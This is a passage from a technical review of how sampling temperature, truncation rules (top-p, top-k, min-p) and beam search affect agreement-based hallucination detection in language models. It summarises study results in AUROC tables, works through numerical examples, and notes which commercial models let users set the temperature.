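This experiment was less sensitive to temperature than most. The program grouped responses by option letter, so the comparison of meanings couldn't fail as it did for Kuhn and colleagues. Top-p also removed the least likely tokens. The program shuffled the options for every response, which adds variation at any temperature because a model that is guessing may choose a different answer when the order changes.

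In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) found that higher temperatures could improve detection for models that call functions, for instance to transfer money or delete data. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters. They generated the judged call at temperature 0 and kept it fixed, so the errors to detect were the same at every resampling temperature. They then drew ten resamples, at T = 1.0 by default. Lowering the resampling temperature to 0.5 reduced AUROC by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 increased AUROC by up to 0.04, but raising it further removed the gain.

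Function calls have a rigid format, and small tuned models probably repeat the same call unless the temperature is fairly high, which would explain the better results with warmer sampling. The gain at 1.5 is at most 0.04, which is modest next to the uncertainty. For a single model, Ye and colleagues put the standard error of semantic entropy's AUROC at 0.049 on a task with 400 requests and 0.073 on one with 200. The error is smaller when temperatures are compared on the same calls, but the gain is still weak evidence, and the loss at 0.5 is more convincing.

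In other experiments the middle of the range is nearly flat. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA, both as released and after three kinds of light fine-tuning:

| Model and score | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| As released, SelfCheckGPT | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |
| LoRA, semantic entropy | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
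| LoRA, SelfCheckGPT | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.889 |
| DoRA, semantic entropy | 0.872 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| DoRA, SelfCheckGPT | 0.889 | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| PiSSA, semantic entropy | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.880 |
| PiSSA, SelfCheckGPT | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.890 |

For the released model, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased SelfCheckGPT's AUROC by 0.03 and barely changed that of semantic entropy. This is consistent with the two-question example in the previous section, where T = 1 suited scores that compare resamples with the judged answer better than scores that compare resamples with each other. The fine-tuned models don't show the pattern reliably, and with DoRA, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was lowest at 1.0. In every row, the choice between these temperatures changed the AUROC by less than 0.04.

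Two studies used detectors that compare the model's internal states across samples instead of its text. Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, measured how much the internal representation of one answer must change to match that of another. With Qwen3-8B, the best average results came at temperatures of about 0.5 to 0.7. Wang and colleagues found that detection with Mistral-7B was generally best around 0.5 and 1.0 and much worse at the extremes. One method in their comparison held up relatively well at the extremes because it asks the model whether its answer is false and so relies less on how the samples are spread.

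*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the best temperature depended on the dataset, though AUROC typically rose as temperature increased from 0.1–0.3 to about 0.7. The curves it presents as representative are for a method that asks the model several times to state its confidence, so they are only indirect evidence that agreement scores follow the same pattern.

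| Study | Models and task | Best temperature found |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT, trivia and reading comprehension | 0.5 |
| Pawar and colleagues | Seven datasets, stacked classifier | 0.5 on AmbigQA, 1.2 on HotpotQA |
| Testoni and Calixto | Ten open models, medical questions | Little difference between 0.6 and 1.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | Eight open models, function calls | About 1.5 |
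| *Small Updates, Big Doubts* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trivia | Little difference from 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, internal states | About 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, internal states | Around 0.5 and 1.0 |

### Reasoning models and long answers

There is much less evidence for models that reason at length before answering, and some of the relevant studies don't report how well agreement predicts errors. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) sampled answers to forecasting questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Up to about 1.6, accuracy stayed within a percentage point or so of 37%, and the confidence the model stated in words stayed near 50%. From the lowest temperature to the highest, agreement between samples fell from 66% to 30%, and the average number of distinct answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Above 1.6 the model began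 producing malformed output, and at 2.0 its accuracy had fallen to 33%.

The tradeoff Kuhn and colleagues describe isn't universal, because here the samples became far more varied over a wide range of temperatures without becoming less accurate. So a threshold chosen at one temperature can't be reused at another. A rule that flags questions with less than 50% agreement would flag many more at T = 1.5 than at T = 0.2, though the model was right equally often at both.

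*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured uncertainty at each step of a reasoning chain by drawing five completions and calculating their entropy. Chains whose entropy kept falling were correct more often than other chains, by 23.1 percentage points at T = 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. The paper interprets these results as a sign that cool sampling understates uncertainty and warm sampling adds noise. However, with 300 questions, each difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so the results don't establish a trend with temperature.

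The entropy of individual tokens is another possible signal. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* found that this entropy rises faster with temperature in wrong solutions than in right ones, but only on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, correct solutions didn't reliably have low entropy, so raising the temperature may not help to separate right from wrong on the questions where mistakes are most likely.

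*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long-form scientific questions, did not vary the temperature because each additional value would have required another 685,000 generations. It also argues that little would be gained, since temperature mainly changes how variable the responses are and not how the uncertainty scores compare. The SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy results above partly support this argument for temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0. The argument is less convincing at high temperatures, where Kuhn and colleagues saw the ranking of two scores reverse on CoQA. Results from one-line answers also may not apply to long ones, because sampling has more chances to pick a stray token in a long answer.

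### When the judged answer changes too

Ye and colleagues kept the judged answer fixed and drew only the resamples at different temperatures. This is the cleanest way to compare temperatures, because drawing the judged answer at each temperature too would change the errors that the detector has to find.

The model in the earlier example gave the right answer to its known question with a probability of 0.9 at T = 1. It would always answer correctly with greedy decoding, but with sampling it would be wrong 10% of the time at T = 1 and 32% at T = 2. An error at T = 1 is easy to detect because about nine in ten resamples would contradict it. Such errors can raise the measured AUROC, but a system that generates its real answers at low temperature would never have made them.

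Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer TriviaQA questions at several temperatures. They trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The classifier examines one answer at a time and does not use agreement between samples, but it still became more accurate as the temperature rose, as did the other attention-based detectors in the comparison.

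Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations at high temperature may differ in character from those at low temperature, or that properties of the softmax function make the high-temperature ones easier to detect. Greater variety among resamples can't explain the easier detection, because there were no resamples. The growing share of wrong answers at high temperatures doesn't explain it either, because the researchers used 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers at each setting and repeated the draw ten times.

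Balancing the two classes keeps the number of errors constant, but the kinds of error can still change with temperature. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on the errors a model makes at low temperature and 0.95 on slips caused by random sampling. If a third of the wrong answers at high temperature are slips, the overall AUROC is 0.78, assuming that the right answers score as before. The AUROC has risen by 0.08 even though the detector is no better at finding the original errors.

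*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) may show the same effect on a smaller scale. It had Phi-3.5-Mini solve 500 mathematics problems at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0 and scored each solution by the entropy of its tokens, again without comparing samples. Several scores based on averages predicted errors steadily better as the temperature rose. Others, such as the solution's total entropy, stayed between 0.78 and 0.84 throughout.

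If the judged answers come from greedy decoding, their accuracy can't change with the temperature, so a change indicates that they were sampled. In the clinical study, DeepSeek-R1-70B's accuracy dropped at T = 1.0, which suggests that Testoni and Calixto judged sampled responses there. This makes the model's high AUROC at that temperature harder to interpret.

Lamb and colleagues found that their fitted temperature raised the AUROC both for answers taken from the most probable cluster, which can change with the temperature, and for separate greedy answers. Temperature doesn't affect the greedy answers, so at least part of the improvement came from better uncertainty scores rather than from errors that were easier to detect.

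## Choosing a temperature without labelled data or full control

The studies in the previous section could compare temperatures because their test questions had known answers. Someone checking a new model on a new task often doesn't have such answers, and several leading commercial models no longer let users change the temperature.

### What tuning costs

A developer can tune the temperature directly by running the same kind of comparison on labelled questions from the new task and keeping the temperature with the highest AUROC. With 1,000 questions, ten temperatures and ten resamples, that takes 100,000 generations, plus comparing meanings within each group of ten. Even then, sampling error would hide differences in AUROC smaller than about 0.02.

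The result is also hard to reuse for other models or datasets. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of semantic entropy at several fixed temperatures. For Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA but 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA. On SVAMP, Falcon-40B's AUROC was 0.768 at its best temperature but 0.654 at the temperature that had worked best on average for other models and datasets.

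### A different temperature for each resample

Cecere and colleagues propose Monte Carlo Temperature, which avoids the choice by spreading the resamples over a range of temperatures. The user sets a minimum, a maximum and a sample count, and the program divides the range into that many evenly spaced values. For five resamples between 0.1 and 1.0, the values are 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. The program generates one resample at each temperature and computes the usual score from all five. Despite the name, the set of temperatures is not random, because drawing five values without replacement from a list of five always gives the whole list.

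They tested the method on four open models and four sets of questions: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SVAMP and the biomedical set BioASQ. They used 1,000 questions from each, or all there were in the case of SVAMP, and generated the judged answer separately at 0.1. They compared the grid with three ways of using one fixed temperature:

- The oracle is the temperature that turned out best on the test questions themselves, which no user could know in advance.
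- The best average temperature is the one that did best on other models and other datasets.
- The random temperature is the average result of 100 random choices.

The grid's AUROC was 3.77% below the oracle's on average. The gap was 5.34% for the temperature that was best on average and 5.85% for a random temperature. The grid beat the best-on-average temperature in 63% of comparisons and the random one in 72%.

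These averages cover five uncertainty scores, and the grid did not help all of them. In the table below, naive entropy is entropy over exact wordings. For P(True), unlike the other scores, the program shows the model a proposed answer and takes the probability the model gives that the answer is true.

| Score | Grid beats best average temperature | Grid beats random temperature | Average shortfall: grid / best average / random |
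|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 12 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 2.3% / 4.5% / 6.0% |
| Number of clusters | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 2.3% / 4.7% / 5.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 3.0% / 5.1% / 6.8% |
| Naive entropy | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 3.1% / 4.4% / 4.5% |
| P(True) | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9.2% / 8.6% / 6.5% |

For P(True), the grid was worse than picking a temperature at random. That score doesn't measure how far the resamples spread, so it benefits less from a range of temperatures. For agreement scores, the method looks better than it does in the headline figures.

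The grid's average advantage over the best average temperature comes entirely from Falcon-40B, where the grid's shortfall was 2.9% and the fixed temperature's was 8.6%. On the other three models, the shortfalls were practically equal, at 4.1% for the grid and 4.0% for the fixed temperature, and the grid did better in 26 of 48 comparisons. The fixed temperature probably suited Falcon-40B so badly because it came from the other three models, which are all instruction-tuned, while Falcon-40B is not. The grid therefore seems most useful for a model unlike any the user has tested before. For a model similar to ones already tested, reusing their temperature worked about as well.

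The 68 comparisons are also not all independent, because they come from only 16 pairs of model and dataset, and most of the scores are different calculations on similar sets of answers. If the grid and the best average temperature were equally good, the grid would still do better in 12 or more of 16 independent comparisons about 4% of the time.

### Is it as good as the best temperature?

Cecere and colleagues also report that the grid reached "statistical parity" with the oracle for every score, model and dataset, meaning they found no significant difference. That is weaker than showing that the two are equal. An AUROC of 0.75 on 1,000 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03, even if right and wrong answers are evenly balanced. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.754 with the grid and 0.824 at the best temperature, and most users would care about a loss of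 0.07. With P(True) on BioASQ, Falcon-7B-Instruct dropped from 0.617 at the best temperature to 0.442 with the grid. The claim of parity is hard to accept there, because sampling error on 1,000 questions is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

However, the oracle's lead is partly due to chance. Among five equally good temperatures, the highest-scoring one would have a measured AUROC about 0.01 above its true value, so every shortfall in the table is somewhat too large. In 13 of the 68 comparisons, the grid scored higher than the oracle.

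A larger concern is that the grid stops at 1.0. Falcon-7B-Instruct did best on TriviaQA at that value, so its best temperature may be higher, and Ye and colleagues got their best results on function calls at 1.5. The two pairs of questions used earlier to explain temperature show how this limit can weaken detection. In the first pair, the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on the known question and 0.5 on the unknown one. In the second, a more confident model gives 0.99 and 0.8. The table shows how much more often two resamples match on the known question than on the unknown one.

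| How the resamples are drawn | First pair | More confident pair |
|---|---|---|
| All at T = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| All at T = 1 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| All at T = 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| One at each of the five grid values | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| All at one grid value, chosen at random | 0.36 | 0.13 |

For the first pair, the grid is a safe choice, performing close to T = 1 and better than a random choice. For the confident model, it gives less than half the separation of plain sampling at 1.0, because four of its five values are too low. The resample at 0.1 adds almost nothing for either. Even on the unknown question in the first pair, it gives the top answer 99% of the time, and the judged answer also comes from T = 0.1, so the two are almost always the same. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), an early study of agreement scores, likewise found that these scores weakened when the temperature dropped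 from 1 to 0.5, and its authors didn't expect such methods to work at all at very low temperatures. A user with a confident chat model could raise the range, but Cecere and colleagues did not test that.

With the grid, a cluster's share of the resamples estimates an average over five distributions instead of the model's own probability at T = 1. On the unknown question in the first pair, the three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1, but their expected shares under the grid are 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. No single temperature produces those shares. This does little harm if the score only has to rank answers by risk, but the grid's 0.69 is not the model's confidence.

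No independent test of the method appears to have been published. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of models that write programs for logic solvers, separately argues for drawing one sample at each of many temperatures. It argues that repeating a few fixed temperatures produces many similar programs and leaves gaps between them. However, the study aims to cover the range of programs a model might write, not to estimate how often the model gives each answer.

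### Fitting the temperature to reference answers

Temperature scaling takes the opposite approach and uses labelled data to fit one temperature. The data can be simpler than direct tuning requires. In the version that Lamb and colleagues tested, the basic step looks for the temperature that makes the reference answers most probable, token by token:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_i \log p_T(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

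Here $x$ is a question and $y$ its reference answer. Suppose a model always chooses between two one-token answers, gives its favourite a probability of 0.9, and is right 70% of the time. The reference answers are most probable when the favourite's probability is lowered to 0.7. The fitted temperature is therefore 2.6, which reduces the favourite's log-odds from 2.20 to 0.85.

This step needs only one pass of the model over each reference answer, without resampling or grading. Lamb and colleagues then added a step that needed both. They tried several strengths of an alternative objective, which pushes the model towards uniform probabilities wherever its most probable token is wrong. To choose among the versions, they sampled answers to 2,000 further questions and compared the model's confidence with whether it was right.

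The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with clusters weighted by the number of samples they contain rather than by the samples' probabilities. The AUROC measures how well semantic entropy predicts whether a separate greedy answer is correct. The calibration error is the average gap between the share of resamples in the largest cluster and the accuracy of that cluster's answer.

| Dataset | AUROC at 1.0 / 0.5 / fitted | Calibration error at 1.0 / 0.5 / fitted |
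|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 / 0.833 / 0.849 | 0.308 / 0.165 / 0.080 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 / 0.749 / 0.758 | 0.487 / 0.319 / 0.155 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 / 0.653 / 0.707 | 0.051 / 0.050 / 0.058 |

On the two datasets that test recall, the fitted temperature gave half the calibration error of the better fixed setting. The gains in AUROC over T = 0.5 were much smaller, and the gain of 0.009 on Natural Questions is within sampling error for 2,000 test questions. On SQuAD, where the model was already well calibrated, fitting made calibration slightly worse. It raised the calibration error of a Mistral model on SQuAD by more, from 0.060 at T = 1.0 to 0.104.

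For this tuned model, a temperature of 0.5 beat 1.0 by 0.06 to 0.08 on every dataset, whereas Ye and colleagues found that tuned models lost accuracy at 0.5 on function calls. So even the rule of thumb that tuned models need higher temperatures can fail.

Lamb and colleagues defend refitting the temperature for each model and dataset as ordinary practice, comparable to fine-tuning a model for a new task. They say a small set of labelled questions is enough, though their own sets were large. Temperature scaling makes labels more useful but still requires them. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over its temperature, which rules out many commercial models.

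### Which models accept a temperature

OpenAI restricts sampling settings when a model reasons before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". The three models that allow this are GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so their sampling settings are fixed. The *Changelog* (2026) entry for GPT-6 Astra confirms that it doesn't accept a custom temperature or top-p, and the November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol doesn't mention a change. An error message quoted in the user forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that a GPT-5 model rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1.

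Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for both models, which always have reasoning switched on. For the previous version on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says temperature must be 1.0 or unset, and top-p 0.99 or unset. Reasoning may not be the only reason for the restriction, because Anthropic's *Migration guide* says it already applied to Claude Opus 5, on which users can turn reasoning off. A user's forum post from April 2026, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, traces the restriction back to Opus 4.7.

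Google's general documentation is more permissive about changing the temperature. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* suggested raising it when responses are too generic or too short. This advice is about the quality of a single response and doesn't cover which temperature is best for detecting errors.

| Model | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Fixed |
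| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic says to omit both |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | 1.0 or unset; 0.99 or unset |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fixed, with top-p at 0.95 |
| Google Cloud, general guide | Adjustable |

A program shouldn't rely on the default temperature, which can vary even among one company's models. Moonshot AI's documentation lists defaults of 0.6 for the Kimi K2 series, 1.0 for its reasoning versions and 0.0 for the older Moonshot-v1 series. At 0.0, resampling would be useless. Reusing a random seed causes a similar problem. Google Cloud's models make a "best effort" to return the same response when a request repeats a seed, so agreement between responses may reflect the seed rather than the model's confidence.

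If the provider fixes the temperature, neither Monte Carlo Temperature nor temperature scaling is possible. The judged answer also cannot be generated at the customary low temperature, so it is another sample at the provider's setting and may contain random errors. One way to avoid this is to follow Lamb and colleagues and take the answer from the largest cluster of resamples. If the provider also withholds token probabilities, as OpenAI does for Astra, the program has to count answers instead, which matters less than losing control of the temperature.

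### What agreement measures when the model reasons first

A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate text before its answer, and each resample contains a new chain. If $r$ stands for a chain, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Most of the variation comes from the first factor, because the answer nearly always repeats the conclusion reached in the chain, which makes the second factor close to 0 or 1. Suppose seven of ten chains end with 1879 as the year the Tay Bridge fell, and three end with 1878. In each case, the model then writes that year as its answer with a probability of 0.99. The answer's token probabilities in any one response would suggest near certainty, even though only 70% of the resamples give the majority answer.

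*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this problem in models that reason about whether a post breaks the rules. Their probabilities for the final label clustered at the two extremes. Sampling many reasoning chains and averaging the results made the probabilities less extreme and caught more violations at a fixed precision. The best temperature was between 0.7 and 1.0. Moderation labels are not factual claims, but if the result carries over, a temperature fixed at 1.0 by the provider is not a bad setting for detection.

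Agreement between such resamples measures how often the whole reasoning process reaches the same conclusion, right or wrong. It also depends on how much the model reasons. Claude Fable 5.2 controls when and how long it reasons, so one resample may include a long chain of reasoning and the next almost none. Users can still set an overall effort level, which probably shifts agreement much as temperature does, so an agreement threshold chosen at one level may not suit another.

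Reasoning also makes each resample more expensive. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, ten direct answers of 20 tokens each cost less than a cent, while ten answers that each follow 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost about 80 cents.

A developer who can't change the temperature can still vary the prompt, for example by rewording the question for each resample. According to Herbold and Lemmerich, repeating a fixed prompt shows the uncertainty of the output, while changing the prompt shows how sensitive the model is to wording. The two scores aren't interchangeable, because a model may give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another. With some labelled questions, the developer can also record how often answers at each agreement rate are right, and report that frequency as the confidence. If the frequency rises steadily with agreement, this corrects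 the calibration without changing the AUROC.

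## Truncated sampling and beam search

Programs usually combine temperature with a second setting that removes improbable tokens before each draw, such as the top-p of 0.9 and top-k of 50 that Farquhar and colleagues used. This keeps stray tokens out of the resamples but also excludes some genuine alternatives. Beam search lists some of the model's most probable answers, along with their probabilities, without any random draws.

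### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Each of these rules deletes some tokens at every step and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as probable as the top one. With min-p at 0.1 and a top token at 0.6, the cut-off is 0.06.

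All three guard against implausible tokens, which a large vocabulary makes likely. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes that such tokens typically have a combined probability of a few percent at each step, and explains why top-p has largely replaced top-k. A fixed k keeps many implausible tokens after "The capital of France is" but may discard good ones after "The story begins with". Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the model is more confident.

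Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 at T = 1, and top-p is 0.9. The first two add up to 0.85, so top-p sampling keeps the first three. At T = 0.5 the first two add up to 0.97, so it keeps only those two.

| Token | T = 1 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.5, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | removed |
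| D | 0.05 | removed | 0.01 | removed |

This assumes that the program applies temperature before truncation. Aboulalaâ gives the order as temperature, top-k, top-p and then rescaling, but notes that this is only a convention. If a program truncated first, token C would remain at T = 0.5 and appear at least once in about 21% of sets of ten draws.

Temperature doesn't change which tokens top-k keeps, because it doesn't change their order by probability. It can change which tokens min-p keeps. With a threshold of 0.1, min-p keeps A, B and C at T = 1 but only A and B at T = 0.5.

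The choice of truncation rule matters more at high temperatures. In the earlier example with 100,000 stray tokens, the right token had a probability of 0.9999 at T = 1. At T = 1.5 its probability is 91%, so top-p at 0.9 removes every stray token. At T = 2 its probability is only 24%, and top-p keeps about 87,000 stray tokens to reach 0.9. At that temperature, min-p at 0.1 still removes all of them, and top-k at 50 reduces the chance of sampling a stray token to about 0.2% per step.

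### Alternatives that can no longer appear

If the four tokens are complete answers, answer D would appear at least once in 40% of sets of ten resamples at T = 1. With top-p at 0.9, it would never appear, even in ten thousand resamples. More resamples only give a more precise estimate of the truncated distribution, whose entropy is 0.88, compared with 1.03 for the full distribution.

The effect is more serious when the model is fairly confident. If the top answer has a probability of 0.9 or more, top-p at 0.9 removes every other answer, so all the resamples are the same. A question on which the model gives its top answer 92% of the time then looks the same as one where it does so 99.9% of the time. Without truncation, ten resamples of the first question would include at least one different answer 57% of the time.

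Lowering the temperature brings more questions into this group. If a question has two possible answers and the top one has a probability of 0.75 at T = 1, that probability rises to 0.9 at T = 0.5, and the top answer becomes the only one left after truncation. The semantic entropy is then zero, even though the other answer has a probability of 0.25 at T = 1.

Truncation works token by token, so in longer answers it can remove a likely answer and keep less likely ones. Suppose the first token of a name has two options, with probabilities of 8% and 92%. The 8% token leads to only one name, which has an overall probability of 0.08. The 92% token leads to 20 equally likely names, each with an overall probability of 0.046. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the 8% token at the first step, and so removes the most likely name, but it keeps 18 of the 20 less likely names.

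### Measurements of truncation

It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because few studies appear to vary top-p alone and measure how well agreement scores predict errors. Many fix top-p at one value.

*INSIDE* (2024) provides some direct evidence on top-k. It introduced EigenScore, which measures how far ten resamples differ in the model's internal representations, and reports that detection depended strongly on temperature but only slightly on top-k. Above T = 1, both EigenScore and a score based on textual overlap became much less accurate. The standard settings were T = 0.5, top-p = 0.99 and top-k = 5. If the top-k test also used T = 0.5, the weak effect of top-k isn't surprising, since tokens ranked below fifth would rarely be sampled at that temperature.

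*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers indirect evidence on top-p, since it did not test whether agreement between samples predicts errors. It measured how far a model's sampled answers were from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Across 13 items, the distance stayed between 0.482 and 0.493 as top-p rose from 0.5 to 1.0. These differences are probably noise, because the unmodified setting varied by about as much between this test (0.489) and a parallel test of temperature (0.479). Top-p may have had little to remove because the tuned model's distribution was already so concentrated.

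*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared nine deterministic decoding methods, which don't include top-p sampling, on questions, summaries, translations and code. The uncertainty scores came from the token probabilities of a single output (the probability of the whole sequence and the average entropy per token), not from agreement between samples. Contrastive search, which avoids repetition, did best on average. With sequence probability as the score, its mean PRR was 0.004 to 0.010 higher than that of greedy decoding on the three chat models. Beam search was sometimes much worse. On Llama3-8B-RLHF, its mean PRR was 0.140, compared with 0.236 for greedy decoding. Each method also produced its own answers, so the errors to detect differed between methods, as well as the scores.

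*Semantic Density* (2024) varied how the judged answer was generated, using diverse beam search, which divides the beams into groups and pushes later groups away from earlier ones. The AUROC of its own score stayed about the same whether the judged answer came from the first, most greedy group or from a later one. Other scores were either consistently worse or unstable. This suggests that the choice of score affects how much the decoding method matters, but it gives little evidence about how to draw the resamples.

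### Using beam search candidates instead of samples

Beam search with width M keeps M partial answers. At each step it extends each one with every possible next token and keeps the M most probable of the resulting texts. At the end it returns M different answers with their probabilities. These are not necessarily the M most probable answers overall, because the search may drop an unlikely opening that would have led to a likely answer. With a width of 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

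In an early test of beam search for hallucination detection, Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.735 with a randomized version, compared with 0.758 with ordinary sampling. The answers were also less diverse, with a diversity score of 0.258 compared with 0.490. The researchers suspected that the search concentrated too much on the most likely texts.

In December 2025, Fadeeva and colleagues proposed using ordinary, deterministic beam search and weighting each candidate by its probability, because random samples often repeat each other. When they drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Gemma 3 4B base, 30–50% of the short answers repeated an earlier one, compared with about 17% of answers with eight or more tokens.

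Duplicates are useful when a program sees only text, because their frequency is its estimate of how likely an answer is. But if the model reports the answer's probability, a second copy adds nothing. The beam estimator therefore counts each candidate $b_i$ once and gives it a weight $w_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(b_j \mid x)}, \qquad \hat U_b = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\left(1 - s(b_i, y_*)\right)$$

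This is the dissimilarity score from the first section, with a weighted average in place of a plain one. In the four-answer example, beam search with M = 3 returns A, B and C with weights of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. If A is the judged answer and the others all contradict it, the estimated dissimilarity is 0.37, compared with a true value of 0.40. The estimate is slightly low because D is missing, but it is the same on every run. An estimate from three random samples would be right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.28.

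### When beam search gives the smaller error

Beam search removes random error but leaves out every answer outside the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues worked out when this is a good trade. Let $m$ be the total probability of the candidates, and let $\mu_{in}$ and $\mu_{out}$ be the average dissimilarity to the judged answer inside and outside the beam. The true dissimilarity is

$$U_D = m\,\mu_{in} + (1-m)\,\mu_{out}$$

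The beam estimate is $\mu_{in}$, so its error is $(1-m)(\mu_{in}-\mu_{out})$. An average over M random samples has no systematic error, and its mean squared error is $\sigma^2/M$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single sample's dissimilarity. Beam search is therefore more accurate when

$$(1-m)\,|\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

A program can calculate $m$ but not $\mu_{out}$. To get a condition that needs only $m$, Fadeeva and colleagues note that the gap between the two averages is at most 1 and that $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, since dissimilarity lies between 0 and 1. Substituting both limits gives

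$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

For M = 10, the threshold is 0.842. The paper describes this as sufficient to guarantee a smaller error, but the last step, setting $\sigma$ to its maximum, doesn't support that. It assumes that random sampling is as inaccurate as it can be, while a guarantee must also hold when random sampling is accurate.

Suppose ten candidates together hold 0.9 of the probability and all agree with the judged answer, while every other answer contradicts it. The beam estimate is 0 and the true value is 0.1, so the error is 0.1. Ten random samples have a slightly smaller typical error, 0.095, even though 0.9 is above the threshold.

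A gap between the means of the two groups itself creates variance, so $\sigma^2$ is at least $m(1-m)(\mu_{in}-\mu_{out})^2$. Substituting this minimum into the first condition gives a valid threshold, $m > M/(M+1)$, or $m > 0.909$ for ten candidates.

Fadeeva and colleagues found that 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions passed the 0.842 threshold, rising to 30–40% for answers of up to three tokens. The share that passes 0.909 cannot be higher. But beam search can be more accurate with far less coverage if the omitted answers resemble the included ones. With a gap of 0.2 and a $\sigma$ of 0.4, ten candidates need to cover only 37% of the probability.

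One of their examples has low coverage. Asked who plays Charlie in the *Santa Clause* films, the model answered "Tim Allen", who plays Charlie's father. Seven of the ten random samples gave the same answer. Beam search found the right answer, Eric Lloyd, which was missing from the random samples, but its probability was only 0.004. The ten beam search candidates had a total probability of about 0.40. The dissimilarity was 0.427 with random samples and 0.313 with beam search, so the wrong answer looked more certain with beam search. That doesn't necessarily harm detection, which depends on how the scores for other questions change.

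### How well it detects errors

The main experiment covered six question-answering datasets and six open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each method used ten candidates to check a greedy answer. The table gives the average PRR.

| Model | Dissimilarity, random samples | Dissimilarity, beam search | Semantic entropy, random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.414 |
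| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.293 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.319 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruct | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.299 |

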